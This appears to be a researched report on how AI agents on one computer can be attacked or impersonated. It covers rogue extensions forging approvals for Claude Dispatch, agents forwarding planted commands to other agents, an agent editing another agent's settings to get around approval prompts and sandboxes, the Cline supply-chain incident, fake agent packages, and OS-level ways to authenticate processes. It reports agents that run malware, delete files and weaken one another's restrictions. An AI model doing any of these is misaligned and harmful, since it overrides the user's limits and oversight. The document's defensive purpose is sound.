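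Approvals in the side panel would have been harder to forge, because a script on claude.ai cannot click there. With Dispatch, the user was supposed to give consent on a page that the extension controlled, so the extension could both make the request and approve it.

Weizman argues in *ThisBash Escape* that a signed-in web session shows only that the browser belongs to someone with access to the account, and doesn't prove that the user authorised a command on their computer. Weizman adds that the extension could reach a second computer signed in to the same Claude account, so a rogue extension on an employee's home computer might run code on a work laptop. The researchers tested the attack only with the browser and Claude Desktop on one machine.

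Forever Security reported the flaw on 14 May. Anthropic accepted the report as valid but closed it as a duplicate of a problem it had already found. According to the researchers, Anthropic said in October that it planned to retire Dispatch by the end of that month. In early November, The Hacker News found that Dispatch was closed to new users but still available to some existing ones. Weizman says that two related features, Claude Code Remote Control and Claude Cowork sessions, allow the same attack, but the published research includes no test of either.

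### How would a rogue extension get there?

Every extension-based attack here requires a hostile extension in the victim's browser with access to the right website. The Dispatch attack also requires Claude Desktop to be open and the feature to be on. These conditions make the attacks harder to carry out than ShadowPrompt, which needed only a visit to a website.

People do install malicious extensions, however. Unit 42 examined extensions that offered AI features and found six categories of malware among them, some in extensions with many users. One extension, "Chrome MCP Server - AI Browser Control", gave its operator remote control of the victim's system. Unit 42 has also seen criminals hijack or buy legitimate extensions and send harmful updates to people who had already installed them. Even if Ana chose her coupon finder carefully, she could be at risk if its owner later sold it.

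Malware can add an extension without asking the user. The Hacker News describes a campaign in which a malicious installer closed the victim's browser and edited its preference files to add a fake note-taking extension. Ana's file converter might add an extension the same way, and that extension could then send orders to her browser agent.

A hostile extension is dangerous even without an agent. LayerX's *A New Vector for Prompt Injection Attacks* explains that extensions can enter questions into the web pages of ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Claude and read the answers, which may contain confidential work. An agent increases the damage because its access is not limited to one website.

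Some critics doubt that anyone can make such agents safe. In *Piloting Claude for Chrome* (August 2025), Willison predicted that the whole idea of an agentic browser extension was "fatally flawed". The messaging flaws only weakly support that view, because developers can fix them by adding ordinary software checks and moving controls out of the web page. Prompt injection is harder to fix and does not need a rogue extension. In August 2026, the security company Zenity showed attacks on five browser agents that required no clicks from the user, according to CTech's *Israeli researchers uncover zero-click attacks targeting AI browsers*.

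Ana can reduce the risk from other extensions by using the agent in a separate Chrome profile. Each profile has its own extensions and logins, so a coupon finder in her everyday profile could not run scripts in the agent's pages. She could also log in to only the accounts the agent needs in that profile. A separate profile would not stop the converter, which can edit the files of both profiles.

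## Can one agent take over another on the same machine?

Researchers have made one coding agent loosen another's restrictions, and in laboratory tests agents have run malware because another agent passed on the command. There is no public record of either happening to an ordinary user. In the best-known incident involving two agents, a tampered release of the coding agent Cline installed OpenClaw on developers' machines in February 2026, but a person was responsible.

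### Why a hijacked agent would want another agent

Suppose Ana installs a second coding agent to check the first one's work. If the second agent reads a project file in which a stranger has planted instructions, it may follow them, and it can easily access the first agent's files. The stranger doesn't need to install a program on the laptop, so a malware scanner may find nothing.

A hijacked agent has less freedom than the file converter, because its own approval prompts and sandbox still apply. Another agent may offer a way around them. Ana's browser agent reads text from strangers all day but cannot run commands on her laptop. An attacker who hijacks it would therefore want to reach her coding agent, which can run commands but reads much less text from strangers.

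An agent can also write convincing requests. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) describes an AI agent that tests other agents by attacking them. In its legal tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted most planted instructions that were openly harmful, but did so far less often when the instructions looked like ordinary steps in the work. Requests between agents usually are ordinary steps in the work, so a harmful one is easy to disguise.

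The hijacked agent can send its target a message, leave text in a file that the target will read, or edit the target's settings.

### Asking the other agent to do it

*The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 models available in July 2025 from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and several open-weight projects. The researchers built simple agents around the models and tried to get each one to install malware on a test machine, delivering the malicious command in three ways.

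| How the command reached the model | Models that ran the malware at least once |
|---|---|
| In a user's message | 17 of 18 |
| Hidden in a document that the agent looked up | 15 of 18 |
| In a request from another agent | 18 of 18 |

For the last test, the researchers set up two agents. One answered the user's questions from a collection of documents and had no terminal. The other had a terminal and only carried out what the first agent sent. They hid a command in a document as tiny white text on a white background. When a user asked an ordinary question, the first agent read the document and forwarded the command, and the second agent ran it. The user still got a correct answer and saw nothing wrong.

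Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 3.3 and Llama 4 each resisted at least one of the other two methods, but all three complied when the request came from another agent. Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models treat other agents as inherently trustworthy.

The 100% figure counts a model as vulnerable if it ran the malware even once across six versions of the prompt, with up to three attempts at each. This standard favors the attacker, but the result does not depend on a few lucky attempts, because the most effective version had a success rate of 100% between agents. The best version hidden in a document had a success rate of about 78%.

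The explanation is less certain than the result, because the researchers changed the message as well as the sender. In the first two tests, the command came with text that pressed the model to ignore what it knew or to act without asking for confirmation, which is a strong sign of an attack. The first agent left this text out when it forwarded the command, so the second agent received only the command, and it had instructions to run whatever it received. It may have complied because running commands was its job and nothing looked suspicious, rather than because the sender was an AI. To separate these explanations, a researcher would have to send the same command, without the added text, from a human user.

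Limiting the second agent's tools helped in one case. When the researchers gave three of the models a tool that could only test a network connection, the attack between agents failed. The second agent took the network address it needed from the message and ignored the rest. But the attack worked on all three models when the tool was based on a file-search program that can also start other programs.

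### Are 2026 models more careful?

Nobody appears to have repeated this experiment on 2026 models. Related tests suggest that newer models are harder to hijack, but that messages between agents remain a weak point.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a large public contest in which people tried to hijack agents with planted text. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 carried out the harmful action only 1–3% of the time, but those attacks did not come from other agents. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) tested attacks sent in messages between agents, in a system of six, and they succeeded 31% of the time, compared with 43% for attacks hidden in the output of tools. However, filters on incoming text never inspected the messages between agents.

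The agent's software can also increase the risk by mislabelling who sent a message. *LivePI* (2026) found that malicious instructions in a group chat worked on every model tested. The software labelled messages from anyone in the group as "user" before passing them to the model, but labelled tool output as tool output. If Ana put two agents in one chat, each might receive the other's messages as though she had written them. A better model would not fix this, because the label is the only information it has about who sent a message.

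Some coding agents start helper agents, often with a cheaper model. *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (2026) tested this in Claude Code, with Opus 5 as the main agent and Haiku 4.5 as the helper. When Opus 5 read the stored information itself, it made one error in 180 trials in each of two tests. When it had to delegate the reading to Haiku 4.5, the whole system's error rate depended on the weaker model. Paying for a better main model may therefore add little protection if a cheaper one reads the risky files.

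Agents may also check each other less over time. *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026) describes a game in which models could pay to verify a teammate's work. Four of the six models tested cut their checking by about 60–85% once the teammate had proved reliable. An attacker who hijacked a long-reliable agent would presumably meet less scrutiny than one who brought in a new agent. However, the model that never learned to trust its teammate did worst in every scenario where something went wrong, almost always because it failed to make a decision in time.

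### Leaving instructions in a shared file

Two agents that never exchange messages can affect each other through the files they share. Ana's browser agent might save a client's notes in the project folder, where her coding agent later reads them. If the notes contain planted instructions, the browser agent has passed them to the coding agent without following them itself. Memory and instruction files are the most useful to an attacker because agents reread them.

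*Bad Memory* (2026) tested planted text in such files, with ten trials for each model and goal. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus never gave away credentials, but the weaker GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku were more susceptible. Every model except GPT-5.2 often followed a planted preference about which software packages to install. Such a preference looks less suspicious than a request for credentials because it resembles a note a programmer would write. Getting a chosen package onto the machine can be as useful to an attacker as stealing a password.

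Success rates for this kind of attack vary enormously with the wording. Leong (2026), in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, planted a note in an agent's memory that claimed special authority and ordered it to delete files. With one particular wording, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each issued the deletion command in all 150 trials. When Leong tried 50 wordings on 29 models or versions of them, the average was much lower:

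- 1.2%, counting only commands that named the protected folder or something inside it
- 12.9%, also counting commands aimed at a folder that contained it
- 20.2%, counting any deletion command

Leong chose the first rule before collecting the data and the second afterwards, so the middle figure deserves some caution. The agents worked with a simulated file system. Their developer's standing instructions did not forbid deletion, and only another note in memory told them to preserve the files. The false claim of authority also mattered less than one might expect, since all ten models in a separate test obeyed a casual note that gave a reason for the deletion but claimed no authority.

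Refusing a dangerous request does not remove earlier unsafe instructions from a shared memory file. In one case in *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol directed two helper agents, one of which was secretly working toward an attacker's goal. Over three sessions, the user asked for a harmless rule in the memory file, then for a wider rule that skipped permission checks on system folders, and finally for the contents of a protected password file. The main agent did not open the password file, but the rule about skipping checks stayed in memory, where a later session or a less careful agent could act on it. The dangerous requests came from the user, so the case is better evidence about leftover instructions than about the hostile helper's influence.

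A sandbox can stop an attack from spreading between agents, whatever the model does. *AgentWorm* (2026) studied attacks that copy themselves from one OpenClaw agent to another, partly by changing an agent's instruction file. OpenClaw has an option to run its tools in a container, a closed-off environment with its own files. Changes made to the instruction file there never reach the real disk and disappear when the session ends. Useful changes disappear too, but a coding agent has to save its work somewhere, and a second agent usually needs to read it.

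### Editing the other agent's settings

In 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that planted text could get GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, to edit its own settings file and turn off its approval prompts. Developers of several agents responded by restricting changes to an agent's own settings. Willison (2025) reports that in September Rehberger found that the restriction did not cover the settings of other agents. An agent hijacked by one piece of planted text could remove a second agent's restrictions, and the second agent could then remove the first agent's.

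Rehberger called this cross-agent privilege escalation and wrote that it was possible with the tools and default settings of the time and "not well mitigated across the board". The finding concerns agents that share a folder, which is common because many coding agents keep some of their settings in the project folder. Ana's second agent therefore treats the first one's settings like any other project file.

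Six months later, Kaplan (2026) independently came across the same problem while testing Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex on Linux, as described in *Privilege Escalation via Confused Deputies in Coding Agents*. Each agent generally refused to weaken its own settings but was willing to weaken the other's. An agent usually became suspicious when it could see the whole plan, but went ahead when it saw only the part that concerned the other agent.

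Codex's sandbox did not prevent this, because it made Codex's own settings read-only but left the rest of the project, including Claude Code's settings, open for editing. Codex, a confused deputy like Hardy's compiler, could therefore stay inside its sandbox and edit a file that Claude Code would load the next time it started. Claude Code would then run outside that sandbox and with fewer prompts.

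Kaplan had told OpenAI that an earlier version of Codex would readily rewrite its own settings, and found newer versions much more likely to refuse. Blocking the write is more dependable than relying on the model to refuse, because a differently worded request may get past the model's judgement. Codex and Claude Code can both take their security settings from a system-level file, but neither had this protection on by default, and a user with two agents would have to configure each separately.

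It is unclear whether Anthropic or OpenAI has since made its agent protect the other's settings. As a short-term fix, every agent could ask the user before changing any known agent's settings. Developers would have to update the list of known agents as new ones appear, and a user in a hurry might approve the change anyway. Willison resolved to run agents in a locked-down container. Giving each agent its own container would not be enough if both could still write to the project folder that holds their settings. An agent that only checks code could instead have read-only access to the project.

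These were demonstrations. The malware known to have edited agents' settings, such as Mini Shai-Hulud, did so with ordinary code and did not need an agent's help.

### The Cline release

In December 2025 the makers of Cline, an open-source coding agent, set up a second AI agent to sort the problem reports filed on the project's GitHub page. This agent used Claude, ran on GitHub's servers and could execute commands. Anyone with a GitHub account could file a report for it to read. In *Clinejection* (2026), the security researcher Adnan Khan explains that an attacker could hijack the agent by planting text in a report, and eventually steal the tokens used to publish Cline.

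Khan tried the attack on a separate copy of the project, where Opus 4.5 followed the planted instruction every time. The rate in the public contest was 1–3%, but that figure averages over many attempts, including weak ones, while Khan's instruction resembled a routine installation step.

Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026, got no useful reply, and published it on 9 February. Cline removed the sorting agent the same day. But someone had already used the flaw, according to *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (Bargury, 2026), which traces the break-in to a report filed in late January. The intruder had apparently found Khan's method in the public test copy. Cline told Khan that it had replaced all its publishing tokens, but later admitted that it had deleted the wrong one and left the stolen token working.

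At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used that token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program on npm. The release was identical to the previous version except for an added step that installed OpenClaw, according to Cline's advisory, *Unauthorized npm publish of cline@2.3.0 with modified postinstall script* (GitHub Advisory Database, 2026). Cline published a clean version at 11:23 and deprecated 2.3.0 at 11:30, so the tampered release was available for about eight hours. Cline's extensions for code editors were not affected.

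*Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026) reports that developers downloaded the compromised Cline package about 4,000 times. That figure is plausible, since *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw* (Plate, 2026) gives 418,545 downloads of the package over the preceding month, or about 4,650 every eight hours on average. The number of people affected is probably lower, because automated build systems also download packages, often repeatedly. Microsoft saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations on the day of the attack, The Hacker News (2026) reported.

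Accounts conflict on what OpenClaw then did. Likhith warns that it sets itself up as a background service that survives a restart, which would give an attacker a lasting foothold. Plate says that the tampered release neither installed nor started this service. OpenClaw's *Install overview* supports Plate's account. It lists separate commands for installing the package through npm and for setting up the service, and the step added to Cline ran only the first. On most machines, OpenClaw would therefore have been inactive until somebody started it.

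Cline rated the incident as low severity, and Plate thought it had "more the character of a prank". Bargury objects to the low rating. The objection is fair if the rating is meant to reflect potential harm, since the intruder could have used the same token to deliver an infostealer. The actual harm to users seems to have been small.

Bargury's title describes an agent that was compromised by one agent to deploy another, but a human wrote the planted text, took the token and chose to install OpenClaw. Bargury thinks this person was probably a bug hunter giving a demonstration, because the same account had just been probing a test project that New Relic, a software company, had set up for bug hunters. The hijacked agent was on GitHub's servers, so one agent did not take over another on a developer's laptop.

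### Has anyone's agent attacked a rival's on purpose?

There is no public evidence that a company has built an agent to attack a competitor's agent on a user's machine, or that a criminal has released an agent for that purpose. Lupinacci and colleagues argue that a malicious developer could disguise a hostile agent as a helpful tool, but they did not test this. The hostile helper that worked with GPT-5.6 Sol was part of a laboratory exercise. In *Agents of Chaos*, a two-week study of attacks on working agents, twenty human researchers tried to break the agents and each agent had its own virtual machine, so the study is not evidence of such attacks either.

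A criminal has little reason to take this route at present. A hostile agent that Ana installed would already be a same-user process, so it could edit her other agents' settings with ordinary code. Using a language model to do this would add expense, and the model might refuse. However, it could let the agent's developer blame prompt injection if Ana discovered that the agent had loosened another's settings. The records on her laptop might show which agent made the change but not whether its developer had intended it, so she would have trouble disproving the claim.

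For commercial reasons, a company might prefer to bias a competitor's agent rather than sabotage it. *Bad Memory* also tested planted text that favoured a particular brand. GPT-5.5 followed the text in all ten trials and Claude Opus in none. An agent that left such a preference in a shared memory file could influence what a competitor's agent recommends to Ana, without stealing anything or changing any permissions.

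## Can another program pass itself off as the agent?

A program can pass itself off as the agent to the user, a tool or an online service. Criminals have released fake copies of Claude Code and OpenClaw, and browser extensions that posed as well-known AI assistants.

Ana's file converter can already copy most of her files, but some of what she gives her agents is never in a file, such as a password she is about to type or her approval of a particular action. A fake agent can ask her for these. Weaker attackers can also use impersonation. For example, her coupon finder can draw a lookalike of her browser agent's side panel, even though it cannot read the real one.

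| Method | What the victim relies on | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Show a fake sidebar or window | Its appearance | Demonstrations of fake sidebars; real attacks with fake AI extensions |
| Take the agent's command name, port or pipe | The name or number | Real attacks on command names; demonstrations on ports and pipes |
| Register a fake tool server under a trusted name | The label in a settings file or marketplace | Real attacks that added rogue servers or claimed an agent's name |
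| Use a paired device's stolen key | Possession of the key | A real theft, but no known use of the key |

### Fake sidebars and extensions

In 2025 the browser security company SquareX built an extension that adds a copy of the Comet browser's AI sidebar to web pages. SquareX's *AI Sidebar Spoofing* describes three tests. In one, the user asked how to sell cryptocurrency and got a link to a fake Binance login page. In another, the sidebar recommended a file-sharing site that asked for access to the user's Gmail and Google Drive. In the third, the user asked how to install a common Mac program. The instructions were correct except for one command, which gave the attacker control of the computer.

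Kaspersky's *AI sidebar spoofing* explains that the extension gets the fake sidebar's answers from a real model and alters only those on topics the attacker has chosen, so Ana could use the fake for weeks without seeing a wrong answer.

The extension needs permission to change the pages Ana visits, which many popular extensions also request, according to SecurityWeek's *AI Sidebar Spoofing Puts ChatGPT Atlas, Perplexity Comet and Other Browsers*. With that permission it could already read and alter those pages, so the attacker's main gain is the one in the third test, where Ana might run a command outside the browser because she trusts the sidebar. Kaspersky called the attack "currently only theoretical".

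Criminals have had more success with fake assistants that people install themselves. Kahllon's *AiFrame* describes 30 Chrome extensions with more than 260,000 users, many of them posing as Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini or Grok. The extension Kahllon examined in detail covered the user's current page with one from the operator's server, so the operator could change the extension's behaviour without submitting a new version to Google. The extension could also send the text of the user's current page to that server. Fifteen of the 30 extensions read email in Gmail.

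Several of the extensions carried the Chrome Web Store's "Featured" label, which users might take as proof that an extension is genuine. About half of the installations belonged to one extension and an identical copy. The copy appeared two weeks after the original left the store, so the total may count some people twice. The operator continued after the store removed the first group, and SC Media's *‘AiFrame’ browser attacks continue with fake authenticator, converter extensions* reports six more extensions that used the same servers.

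Malware can also replace an extension the user already has, as Needle Stealer does with cryptocurrency wallets. Malwarebytes' *Malicious trading website drops malware that hands your browser to attackers* (2026) found it on a website for a fake AI trading assistant called TradingClaw. According to Pogorelec's *Fake AI trading agent steals crypto wallet passwords* (2026), the malware looks for any of seven wallet extensions, closes the browser and puts a malicious copy in the extension's folder. When the user next unlocks the wallet, the copy sends the password to the attacker.

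These real attacks targeted wallets, not agents. Ana's browser agent is also an extension with files in her browser profile, so similar malware might be able to replace it and collect whatever she types into it.

### Taking the agent's command name

When a user types "claude" in a terminal, the shell searches a list of folders and runs the first program it finds with that name, without checking who wrote it. An npm package can add a command under any name its author chooses, including the name of a real agent.

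*Sneaky NPM packages targeting Claude Code* (McCarty, 2025) describes an npm package that passed itself off as Claude Code. It contained the real Claude Code plus three extra files, and its npm page linked to Anthropic's own code repository, which was possible because npm does not verify such links. After a user installed the package, the command "claude" started the fake program, which looked for the user's Claude login and then ran the real agent with extra code inside it. The agent worked normally while the extra code sent prompts, conversations and login details to the attacker. The attacker's server could also send commands back, such as one that switched the user's requests to a different model. The package had been online since August 2025, and its author had published 19 versions by the time McCarty's team found it in late October.

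*GhostClaw Unmasked* (Palas, 2026) describes another npm package that posed as an installer for OpenClaw in March 2026 and claimed the command "openclaw". It installed an infostealer that also gave its operator remote control. The package had just over 180 downloads after a week, according to ThaiCERT's *Malicious npm Package “OpenClaw” Distributes GhostLoader Malware to Steal Sensitive Data* (2026), so it probably reached few people.

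A fake agent can leave behind changes that affect the real one. Xygeni's *FauxCode When Your Reverse-Engineered Claude Code Quietly Routes Through the Attacker* (2026) describes "heibai", a working copy of Claude Code with a fake login page that collected phone numbers and passwords. heibai also changed the address where Claude tools send requests, both in Claude's settings and in the terminal's startup files. If a user had then deleted heibai and installed the real Claude Code, their requests would still have gone to the attacker's server, which posed as Anthropic's.

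Xygeni accuses a second publisher of secretly relaying users' requests, but the evidence is weaker. The relay code in that publisher's packages stays inactive unless someone sets a different server address, and Xygeni does not show that anyone did.

### Taking the port or pipe first

*Man-in-the-Machine* (Bui, Rao and colleagues, 2018) examined the same problem in older software, looking at how programs on one computer connect to each other. Any program can listen on a port numbered 1024 or higher if no other program is using it. If a fake server starts before the real one and takes its port, clients connect to the fake. Some real servers then move to the next port on a list without telling the user, so the fake can connect to the real server and read the messages it relays between the client and the real server.

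Named pipes on Windows, which are channels that programs find by name, have a similar weakness. The first program to create a pipe controls who else may use its name.

Bui and colleagues list 13 vulnerable products. Seven of them, including five password managers, let an attacker pose as the server or sit between server and client. The researchers do not give the total number of products they tested, so these figures are not a failure rate. They found that cloud storage programs such as Dropbox were generally designed more carefully. They reported the flaws to the developers, and their results describe software from 2018, not current versions.

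Dashlane, one of the seven, had a browser extension that sent the Dashlane app the contents of every page the user visited. The app checked that the program connecting to it was a genuine browser running under the user's account, but the extension didn't check that the app was genuine. The researchers' fake app therefore received the pages, along with any passwords the user typed into them.

Sticky Password's extension sent its access key to whichever program was listening on the expected port. A fake app could collect the key, release the port and wait for the user to restart the real app. It could then use the key to request all the user's passwords. A local agent that protects its port with a token has the same weakness if its client hands the token to any program that answers.

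The study's attacker was a second user of the same computer, such as a guest whose programs kept running in the background. The results therefore matter more on a shared family computer or office workstation than on Ana's laptop. There appears to be no public case of malware taking over a local agent's port.

### Fake tool servers

A coding agent's settings list its MCP servers by name, each with a web address or a command that starts the server. If the converter kept the name of Ana's hosting service but changed the address, the agent would send its requests to the converter's server, perhaps with her hosting token. The fake server could forward them to the real service so that everything seemed to work. It could also insert instructions into the results, and the agent might follow them.

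The malicious npm packages that Endor Labs described added new entries to such lists. Ana might notice a new entry if she looked, but a changed address under a familiar name would be harder to spot.

Attackers can also claim a trusted name in a public marketplace. *Fake Clawdbot VS Code Extension Installs ScreenConnect RAT* (Eriksen, January 2026) reported an extension called "ClawdBot Agent", after the name OpenClaw then used. The real project had never published a VS Code extension, so the attackers could register the name first. Their extension worked as a coding assistant with seven AI providers, which gave users little reason to suspect it. On Windows, it also installed remote-access software that connected to the attackers' server. Microsoft removed the extension quickly.

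### Stolen device keys

Someone who copied the private key of Ana's phone or laptop could impersonate that paired device to OpenClaw's gateway. The infostealer in Hudson Rock's report stole such a key, but there is no evidence that anyone used it to connect.

In its demonstration, Oasis Security registered a new device instead of using a stolen key. NHI Mgmt Group cites the demonstration as a reason to treat device pairing as an identity control.

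Ana could find an unfamiliar device in her list of paired devices and remove it, but a stolen key would not add a device to that list. She would have to notice the unexpected activity, remove her own device and pair it again with a new key.

### A trusted path to the user

A trusted path is a channel between the user and a program that other programs cannot imitate or intercept. Some Windows computers, for example, require the user to press Ctrl+Alt+Delete before logging in. Ordinary programs cannot capture that key combination, so the login screen that follows is the real one.

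Users can't reliably tell whether a password prompt in a terminal window is genuine, because legitimate programs ask for passwords there too. The fake OpenClaw installer showed progress bars and then asked for the user's system password, supposedly to store credentials in the macOS Keychain. It tested each password against the operating system and reported an error if the password was wrong, as a real prompt would.

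A browser could reserve part of its window for a signal that identifies its own agent, and keep pages and extensions from drawing there. SquareX's fake sidebar was part of the web page, so it could not have shown the signal there. But Ana would have to notice that the signal was missing, and the fake sidebar would otherwise look right.

A trusted path must also show what the user is approving. Bui and colleagues tested a USB security key that confirms a login when the user touches its button but cannot show which login it is confirming. On Windows, a malicious program kept sending the key requests to log in to the victim's account, and in every test the user's first touch approved the attacker's request. To the user, the first touch only seemed to do nothing. If Ana's coding agent asked for a fingerprint before running a command, the prompt would therefore need to show the command in a window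 that other programs could not change.

### Checking programs and names

Windows and macOS can check a developer's cryptographic signature on a program, which would expose an altered copy of a signed agent. The signature identifies the program's maker but does not show that the program is doing what the user wants. The download from the TradingClaw site included a genuine Microsoft program, which passed Windows' reputation check and then loaded a malicious file from the same folder. The fake Clawdbot extension installed genuine remote-access software with the attackers' server in its settings. The fake Claude Code was a script that ran inside Node.js, a common program for running JavaScript, so checking the running program's signature would have identified only Node.js.

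A Windows program that creates a named pipe can ask the system to refuse if the name is already in use, which helps against fake servers. The messaging app Keybase did this, which stopped an attacker from inserting itself between the app's two parts. But researchers could start a modified copy of Keybase's background service before the real one. The real service then failed without a warning, and a user who signed in would have approved the attacker's copy. An agent that cannot get its usual port or pipe should therefore stop and tell the user.

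When an agent starts a tool server itself, it can use a channel that has no name for another program to claim. The agent creates both ends of the channel and gives one to the server, so no other user's program can claim either end first. Many MCP servers already run this way. The method works only when one program starts the other, and it does not help if malware has changed the command that starts the server.

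In mutual authentication, the client and server each verify the other's identity. If they share a secret, for example, the client can send a random number, and the server can return a value calculated from that number and the secret. A fake server cannot calculate the value without the secret. The client never sends the secret, so the fake server cannot collect it the way it could collect Sticky Password's access key.

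Both programs must keep the secret private. Dashlane encrypted its messages, but the secret it used to encrypt them was in the browser extension's code, where anyone could read it. The converter could likewise read a secret stored in a file on Ana's laptop.

The user can help two programs verify each other when they first connect, but both programs must wait for the user's confirmation. In 2018, 1Password showed a six-digit code in the browser and in its app and asked the user to confirm that the codes matched. The user confirmed this only in the app, so a fake app could skip the question and the browser extension would still connect to it.

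A native program can use the operating system to identify the process at the other end of some connections, but a browser extension cannot. Extensions can instead use native messaging, in which the browser starts a local helper program and connects the extension to it through a private channel. The password manager Password Boss used this method, but its helper then contacted the main app through a named pipe open to every logged-in user, so an attacker could still intercept the passwords there.

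## How can two programs on one machine prove who they are?

When Ana's editor connects to her coding agent, the operating system records which account started the editor, which process it is and, on some systems, who signed the program. If the two programs connect through a suitable channel, the agent can get these facts from the operating system instead of relying on a name in a message. The account is the easiest to get, but Ana's file converter runs under the same account, so the account alone can't distinguish the converter from the editor.

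### Linux

Linux programs can connect through a Unix domain socket, which works much like a network connection but usually has a file path instead of a port number. According to the Linux man-pages project's *unix(7)* (2026), a client needs write permission on the socket to connect. If the agent keeps its socket in a folder that only Ana's account can open, a guest with another account on the laptop cannot connect. Some older Unix systems ignore a socket's permissions, and Linux also has "abstract" sockets, which have no file and so no permissions.

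Web pages also cannot connect to a Unix socket, because browsers do not let a page's code open one. Websites were able to reach Claude Code's editor extensions and OpenClaw's gateway because both listened on a network port. However, OpenClaw's dashboard also runs in a browser, so it could not use a Unix socket directly.

Once a client has connected, the agent can ask the kernel for the client's peer credentials, which on Linux are its process, user and group IDs. The kernel records them when the client connects, so the client can't forge them. BSD systems have a similar call that returns the user and group IDs. Arch Linux's *getpeereid(3bsd)* describes this call as reliable in both directions, so the client can also check the server. Linux provides these credentials only for Unix sockets, so an agent that listens on the loopback address can't get them the same way.

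The editor and the converter have the same user number, so a developer might try to tell them apart by process number. Linux publishes details of each process under its number, including the location of the program's file. The agent could look up this location and refuse any client that isn't the editor.

This is unsafe because Linux reuses process numbers. Boccassi (2024) explains in *PID FDs* that the system can assign at most 2²² of them, about 4.2 million, before it starts again. Any program can use up numbers by starting new processes. If the converter connects and then exits, the agent may look up the number after another program has received it. A process can also switch to running a different program without changing its number. Even if the number is correct, systemd's *sd_bus_creds_get_pid(3)* tells developers not to use the file's location for security decisions, because someone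 may have replaced or removed the file in the meantime.

A process handle, which Linux calls a pidfd, solves the reuse problem because it refers to one process and never to a later one with the same number. Since kernel version 6.5, a program can get a handle for the process at the other end of a Unix socket. Boccassi reports that several basic parts of Linux have adopted handles, including D-Bus, which carries messages between desktop programs, and polkit, which decides whether a program may do something that normally requires an administrator. Polkit previously compared processes' start times to detect reused numbers.

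A program can also pass an open connection to another program. In *document the assumption that makes our use of credentials-passing secure*, McVittie considered whether an attacker could exploit this by sending D-Bus a malicious message and then passing the connection to a program with administrator rights. D-Bus is safe from this attack because the kernel keeps the credentials from when the connection began, so D-Bus still attributes the message to the attacker. For the same reason, if Ana's editor opens a connection and a helper program inherits it, the agent will attribute the helper's messages to the editor.

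A handle also does not identify the app a process belongs to. In *On the Usefulness of SO_PEERPIDFD*, the developer swick points out that each system for sandboxing Linux apps records an app's identity differently, and that one of them, Firejail, has basically no way to look it up. As an approach, swick describes creating a separate socket for each running app and labeling it with the app's identity. Wayland, the newer Linux display system, supports this, and a version for D-Bus was still under discussion when swick wrote. The approach works only if the app cannot reach any other socket. The converter runs outside a sandbox, so it can use the general socket that Ana's ordinary programs use.

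Some Linux systems also give each process a security label, which the kernel can report to the other end of a connection. Labels could distinguish two programs running under one account, but ordinary desktop programs often share a label.

### Windows

Windows programs often connect through named pipes. A developer can give a pipe an access list of the accounts that may use it, and Windows checks the list when a client connects. According to Microsoft's *Named Pipe Security and Access Rights*, Windows lets everyone, including anonymous users, read from a pipe without a developer-supplied list, but gives full control only to the pipe's creator, administrators and the system itself. An agent whose replies contain private files should therefore set its own list.

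The list can also limit a pipe to one login session, which keeps out remote users and anyone else logged in to the computer. The converter runs in Ana's session under her account, so it can still connect. Developers also have to choose the permissions carefully, because the general right to write to a pipe includes the right to create another server end for it, which a client could use to pose as the server.

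Microsoft's *ImpersonateNamedPipeClient function (namedpipeapi.h)* describes how the server can temporarily take on the client's security context. If a server with administrator rights then opens a file, Windows checks the client's rights instead of the server's. This could have protected the billing file in Hardy's story. It does not help Ana's coding agent, because the converter has the same rights as the agent.

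On Windows, a server can also look up the client's process number. Synacktiv, a security company, writes that developers often check whether the number is the one they expect or whether a trusted authority has signed the client's program. Forshaw (2019), a Google security researcher, showed several ways to make the number point to the wrong process and concluded that developers should not base security decisions on it. As on Linux, the number identifies the process that opened the pipe, which may not be the one using it. Forshaw found no programs supplied with Windows that relied on the number for security, but other researchers had found programs from other companies that did, including Check Point's antivirus software.

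Windows also gives each process an integrity level of low, medium, high or system. Most programs that Ana starts run at medium, and those she approves as an administrator run at high. A program can't normally change files or processes at a higher level, even if the access list allows it. But Microsoft's *Windows Integrity Mechanism Design*, written for Windows Vista, explains that this restriction doesn't apply between medium-level programs. The converter, the editor and the coding agent would all run at medium. Integrity levels would help more if the agent ran at a higher level than the converter, but a hijacked agent could then do much more damage.

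### macOS

macOS can go further and check which developer signed a program. Its programs can exchange messages through XPC, Apple's system for connecting apps to their helpers and background services. OBTS's *Mac, Where's My Bootstrap* (2024), a conference talk on Mac security, notes that any process can reach a global XPC service by default, so the service has to check its callers.

The process number is as risky on macOS as on the other systems. Computest Sector 7's *Don’t Talk All at Once!* (2023) describes how an app could send a message and immediately start another program under the same number, so that the service might check the wrong program. The recommended alternative is the audit token, an identifier from the kernel that also changes when a process switches to another program. In *Supported public API to prebind a macOS process occurrence*, a thread on Apple's developer forum,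 an Apple support engineer calls it the "canonical identifier" for comparing processes. Developers still have to match each token to the right message, and Computest Sector 7's article is mainly about a way to spoof tokens.

A service can also set a code-signing requirement, which makes macOS check the developer's signature on the client's program. Apple's *XPC updates* lists checks added in March 2024 that let a service require a client to come from the same developer team or hold a particular entitlement. An example requirement in *How can I create a more complex XPCPeerRequirement?* accepts only two named programs from one team. If Ana's coding agent required the editor's signature, macOS would reject a connection that came directly from the converter.

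Apple introduced a newer XPC interface for its Swift language in 2023, but an engineer explained in *Confused by new Swift XPC API's xpc_listener_t and xpc_session_t types* that it did not support checking a client's signature until macOS 26. Apple's *setPeerRequirement(_:)* documents the check added in that release.

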